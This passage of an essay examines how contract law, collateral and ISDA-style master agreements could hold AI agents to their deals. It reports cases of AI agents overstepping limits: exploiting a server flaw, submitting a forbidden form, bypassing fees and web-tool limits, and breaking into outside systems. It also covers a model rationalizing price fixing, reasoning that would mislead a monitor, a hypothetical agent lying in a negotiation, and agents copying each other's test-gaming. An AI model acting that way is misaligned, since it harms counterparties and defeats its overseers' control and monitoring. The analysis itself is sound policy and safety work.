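| An unforeseen event | A court or arbitrator can interpret the terms | The program follows its code, even if the result is absurd |
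| Main weakness | The principal may be insolvent or hard to reach | The deciding system may be too complex to verify |
| Best use | A deal negotiated by a language model agent | A small, fixed task, such as releasing a payment |

Companies can combine programs with contracts. A short program that both sides have checked could hold a deposit, while a contract covers what the agents do.

### What a principal can guarantee

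A contract deters a breach most directly when the company that would pay for the breach also controls whether it happens. A bank can order its traders to honor a swap. A company can likewise order its AI agent to honor a commitment, but recent incidents at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show that the agent may not comply.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic both developed and used the agent in these cases, so it had more control over the agent than most companies would have.

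The tasks did not call for attacks. A Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), says that in most of the cases Claude could not finish a task as instructed and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic calls this persistence. It thought clearer limits in the instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but noted that users give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

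*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that although Anthropic judged the workarounds' real-world impact minimal, it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked reliably. A company whose agents buy supplies from other firms could not do the same without stopping its business.

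Testing before release does not remove the problem. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misconduct this severe. The assessment also cites a business test in which a Claude model rationalized fixing prices, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. A model's stated principles are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when a deal is at stake.

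Liability can still help. Suppose an agent breaks 2 percent of its deals against its principal's wishes, and each breach costs the other side $100,000. A principal that must compensate the other side expects to pay $2,000 per deal. If monitoring costs $500 per deal and halves the breaches, the principal should buy it, because it saves $1,000 per deal in expected compensation. Without liability, the principal has little reason to buy it. Liability therefore reduces breaches and moves the remaining losses to the principal, but it does not guarantee the agent's conduct.

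Ordinary law may leave gaps in liability for what AI agents do. Hadfield and Koh note that legal systems seldom hold people liable for acts they could not foresee or control, and that a principal is generally liable only for acts within its agent's actual or apparent authority. Blycha and colleagues reply that published incidents have made this kind of harm foreseeable, even if nobody can predict the exact act. They also cite a Canadian case in which Air Canada unsuccessfully argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A master agreement could settle the question between two companies by making each responsible for any agent that uses its credentials.

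### An invented contract for computing capacity

The companies Alder and Birch and all the figures that follow are invented. Alder designs drugs, and Birch rents out AI chips. They have signed a master agreement, and their agents negotiate individual deals under it.

Alder's agent books 1,000 chips from Birch for 30 days at $2 per chip per hour, or $1.44 million in total. Alder pays for each day's use, $48,000, on the following day. Birch has placed $150,000 with an independent custodian as security. On the morning of day 11, another customer offers $2.45 per chip per hour for the same chips, and Birch's agent gives them to that customer.

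**Authority.** The master agreement lists the credentials that each company's agents must present and limits each deal to $2 million. Alder's agent checked Birch's credential before booking. According to Blycha and colleagues, current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The master agreement identifies who is responsible. Alder also doesn't have to rely on the assurance of Birch's agent, which is the mistake the London banks made with the councils in *Hazell*.

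The record includes a booking, signed by both agents, that gives the number of chips, the price and the dates. The companies number their messages, as FIX users do, and each measures the computing time delivered.

**Breach.** Alder's work stops, so its agent detects the problem at once and sends Birch a notice. ISDA's form would give Birch one local business day to fix a missed delivery, which could leave Alder without chips over a weekend. This agreement gives Birch one hour. The hour passes without a fix, and Alder terminates the deal without having to show whether Birch ordered the switch or Birch's agent made it alone.

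**Valuation.** Four other suppliers quote $2.50, $2.55, $2.65 and $2.95 per chip-hour for replacement chips. As in ISDA's 1992 quotation method, Alder discards the highest and lowest quotes and averages the other two to get $2.60. Replacing the 480,000 chip-hours in the remaining 20 days costs Alder an extra $288,000. Alder still owes $48,000 for day 10, so after netting, Birch owes Alder $240,000.

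**Collateral.** The custodian pays Alder the $150,000 deposit, which leaves a claim of $90,000 against Birch.

Birch argues that Alder's agent agreed to release the chips early. An arbitrator finds no message in either company's records showing that agreement and orders Birch to pay. If Birch had supplied slower chips instead, the arbitrator might have needed an expert to decide whether they met the description.

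Netting and the deposit greatly reduce Birch's incentive to break the deal. Breaking it brings in an extra 45 cents per chip-hour, or $216,000. Without netting or a deposit, Birch would lose $288,000 only if Alder managed to collect, so breach would be profitable on average if the chance of collection were below 75 percent. With both, Birch is sure to lose the $48,000 that Alder keeps and the $150,000 deposit, so breach loses money on average if Alder has more than a 20 percent chance of collecting the other $90,000.

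A small program could reduce the exposure further by releasing Alder's payment every hour as the chips run. Alder would then owe at most $2,000 at any time, which protects Birch if Alder fails. But Alder would have less to withhold if Birch broke the deal, so Birch would have to post a larger deposit to give Alder the same protection.

The comparison with ISDA holds closely in this case because the promise has a market price, the breach is visible, and two companies with assets are responsible for the deal. The agents negotiated the deal and one of them broke it, but the companies signed the master agreement, posted the collateral and owed the money.

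### A promise not to deceive

Suppose the same master agreement forbids each company's agent from deceiving the other or exploiting flaws in its software. During the original negotiation, Birch's agent falsely said that another customer had offered $2. Alder's agent would otherwise have bought the chips for $1.90, so the false statement cost Alder $72,000 over the 30 days.

| | Supplying the chips | Not deceiving the other agent |
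|---|---|---|
| Authority | Birch's credential covers the deal | The credential covers the negotiation, though Birch never approved the lie |
| Record | Booking and measured computing time | The statement is on record, but not whether it was true |
| Breach | Alder's work stops | Alder may never notice |
| Valuation | Quotes for replacement chips | An estimate of the price without the lie |
| Collateral | Based on likely price changes | An agreed sum with no market price behind it |
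| Ruling | Mainly a matter of comparing records | Requires evidence from inside Birch |

The low chance of detection is the biggest problem. If Alder would discover only one such lie in twenty, compensation would have to exceed $1.44 million, the price of the whole contract, to make lying unprofitable. A court may refuse to enforce a sum so far above the loss. Large fixed sums would also punish honest mistakes, unless Alder had to prove that the agent meant to deceive.

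That would be difficult to prove. Birch's agent might have invented the rival offer to get a better price, or it might have misread an old email. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but an arbitrator should not simply trust what they write. For example, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. Anthropic investigated and found that the model had dismissed strong evidence to the contrary, and that its reasoning would also have misled one of the company's monitoring tools.

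A second method Anthropic used might also help in a dispute. It restarted models from points partway through the recorded incidents and changed the evidence they were given. Stronger evidence that the systems were real had little effect on Mythos 5 until it was unambiguous. Another model, Opus 4.7, attacked much less often when given clues that nobody had authorized the attack. An arbitrator could restart Birch's agent just before the false statement, with the old email removed. If the agent still invented a rival offer, misreading the email would be a less likely explanation. This use is an inference. It would require Birch to keep the exact model, its instructions and the full record, and to let an outsider use them.

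A promise not to exploit software flaws may be even harder to police, because the principal may not know of the breach. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones. That search missed a set that Anthropic identified only in August, which contained an incident from January 2026. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, and software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. Few companies could run a search that large, and a counterparty would have to ask for access.

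A standard can replace part of the promise with duties that are easier to check. For example, each company could promise to keep its agents' records for a year, let an independent auditor inspect a random sample, and report any known break-in within 24 hours. An auditor can tell whether a record is missing without judging what an agent intended. These duties would make deception more likely to be discovered, though many lies would still go unnoticed.

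### Agents without assets or fixed identities

An agent owns nothing that Alder could seize. This hardly matters when the agent acts for an established company like Birch, because Birch owes the debt. It matters more when the principal is a shell company with $10,000 in its account. Alder could then insist on a larger deposit or a guarantee from the shell's owner, as dealers do with weak counterparties. Making the agent a legal person would not solve the problem because, as Hadfield and Koh point out, the agent would still need assets in its own name that a court could seize.

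Copying agents creates a different problem, because Birch could run 100 copies of its agent, shut down one that had cheated and start another. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) notes that agents that can appear and disappear this way may lack the stable reputation that long-term cooperation needs. Attaching the reputation to Birch would make a breach by any copy count against the company, but it wouldn't limit how much the copies could promise together. If each could make a $2 million deal, the 100 copies could promise $200 million. The master agreement therefore needs to limit their total. Even then, a counterparty wouldn't know what Birch had promised to others, which was the problem AIG's counterparties faced.

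Public records of past breaches would help only if agents and their principals could not alter them. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Pei in which players can manipulate their records. In this model, cooperation always breaks down if players stay in the game for a long time, but it can sometimes survive if they stay for a moderate time. An outside registry would be safer than records that each company keeps about itself.

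### Speed and bargaining power

Even a fast human ruling takes hours, and agents can make thousands of deals in that time. But people don't have to approve each deal. ISDA's committees write definitions in advance, and companies could likewise agree on limits that software applies immediately. Alder and Birch might agree to stop all new deals between them once a disputed sum exceeded the deposit. Birch's debt of $240,000 would trigger the stop, and people would then decide who was right.

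Reversing a disputed deal works less well if other deals depend on it. Alder's agent might already have resold half its chips to three companies, whose agents had resold them again. Reversing every deal could be impossible by the time of the ruling. Monetary compensation, modeled on close-out netting, would usually be more practical.

Bargaining power is a harder problem. Dealers could end up on either side of a swap, so they had some reason to write terms that were fair to both. A small shop will almost always be the buyer when it deals with a large cloud company, and the cloud company will write the terms. Using a better agent may not help the shop. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* tested agents in a bargaining task where they wrote their own contracts, in forms ranging from ordinary language to code. The agents performed poorly when the two sides had unequal positions.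 In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, agents got less value from their contracts than a simple program that made concessions by a rule of thumb, and they often left out terms covering later events.

Stronger negotiators could create another problem. Hadfield and Koh explain that you can gain by bargaining through someone less desperate for a deal than you are. With AI agents, a principal may be able to choose how stubborn its negotiator is. If the shop and the cloud company both choose very stubborn agents, they may fail to agree on a deal that would have benefited both.

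A neutral standard form would give the shop a decent starting point, so its agent would not have to invent one. Buyers could also jointly withhold business, as investors did to make brokers fill in FIX tags, though competition law limits what they may coordinate. Neither measure would give the shop a dealer's influence over the form. Consumer law protects people from some unfair terms, but small businesses often get less protection.

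### When agents break promises together

ISDA's collateral system can absorb one firm's default more easily than many at once. AI agents may be especially prone to simultaneous breaches, because competing companies often build on the same model. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of an agent could make the same mistake at many firms, so the errors would not average out.

Suppose 100 companies each have one contract like Birch's, and each company's agent has a 2 percent chance of breaking it, at a cost of $288,000. The average total loss is $576,000. If the breaches are independent, a shared fund of $2 million will cover all the losses more than 99 percent of the time. If the agents all run on one model and always fail together, the average loss is the same, but there is a 2 percent chance of losing $28.8 million, and the fund would cover only about 7 percent of that.

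*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides evidence that misconduct can also spread from one agent to another. Its 17 experiments included 20,111 agents, most running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming task whose tests included a faulty one that no correct answer could pass. The instructions told agents to report the problem if they could not finish and prohibited writing code just to satisfy the faulty test, so agents could pass all the tests only by breaking that rule.

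Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams could read a shared record of each other's earlier submissions. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Seeing a cheat mattered even when the system had rejected it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents who then saw them, 59 still cheated.

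Vaid also placed 256 agents in networks where each could see the work of six neighbors. Vaid instructed one agent to cheat every time, and it did. No submission carried a label showing acceptance. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But when the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

These agents broke an instruction about a coding task and had made no promise to another company, so the numbers do not predict how often agents would break contracts. They do show that one breach can make others more likely, even among agents that rarely misbehave alone. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A market that used several unrelated models might therefore be safer than one that relied on a single model. In *AI Agents in Financial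 Markets*, Gong (2026) similarly expects the danger to the whole financial market to depend less on how intelligent the models are than on how varied they are and how much infrastructure they share, though the paper does not fully test this.

Collateral requirements could take shared models into account. SIMM, the industry's formula for initial margin, requires more security when losses are likely to occur together. Suppose Alder could lose $300,000 on a contract with Birch and $400,000 on one with another supplier. SIMM's core formula would require $500,000 of security if the two risks were unrelated and $700,000 if the losses always occurred together. Applying the formula to AI models is an inference, and someone would first have to estimate how closely the models' failures are related. Banks have decades of price data for making such estimates, but nobody has comparable data on agents'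 breaches.

Vaid's results also complicate the use of reputation. The diamond dealers' club posted a defaulter's picture where every member would see it. If a registry for AI agents published exactly how an agent had cheated, other agents might read the entry and copy the method, even though it was listed as misconduct. It would be safer to publish the company's name and the amount it owed, and share the method only with investigators. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record stops it from spreading.

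When agents could see one cheater, 61 of 80 cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one honest agent posted a warning, and 2 did after two warnings. Warnings worked better if they came early. In another experiment, 82 percent still cheated after a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20 percent if the cheat had no label. Companies that share a standard would therefore need a way to send warnings within minutes, before other agents' software records the breach as a successful deal.
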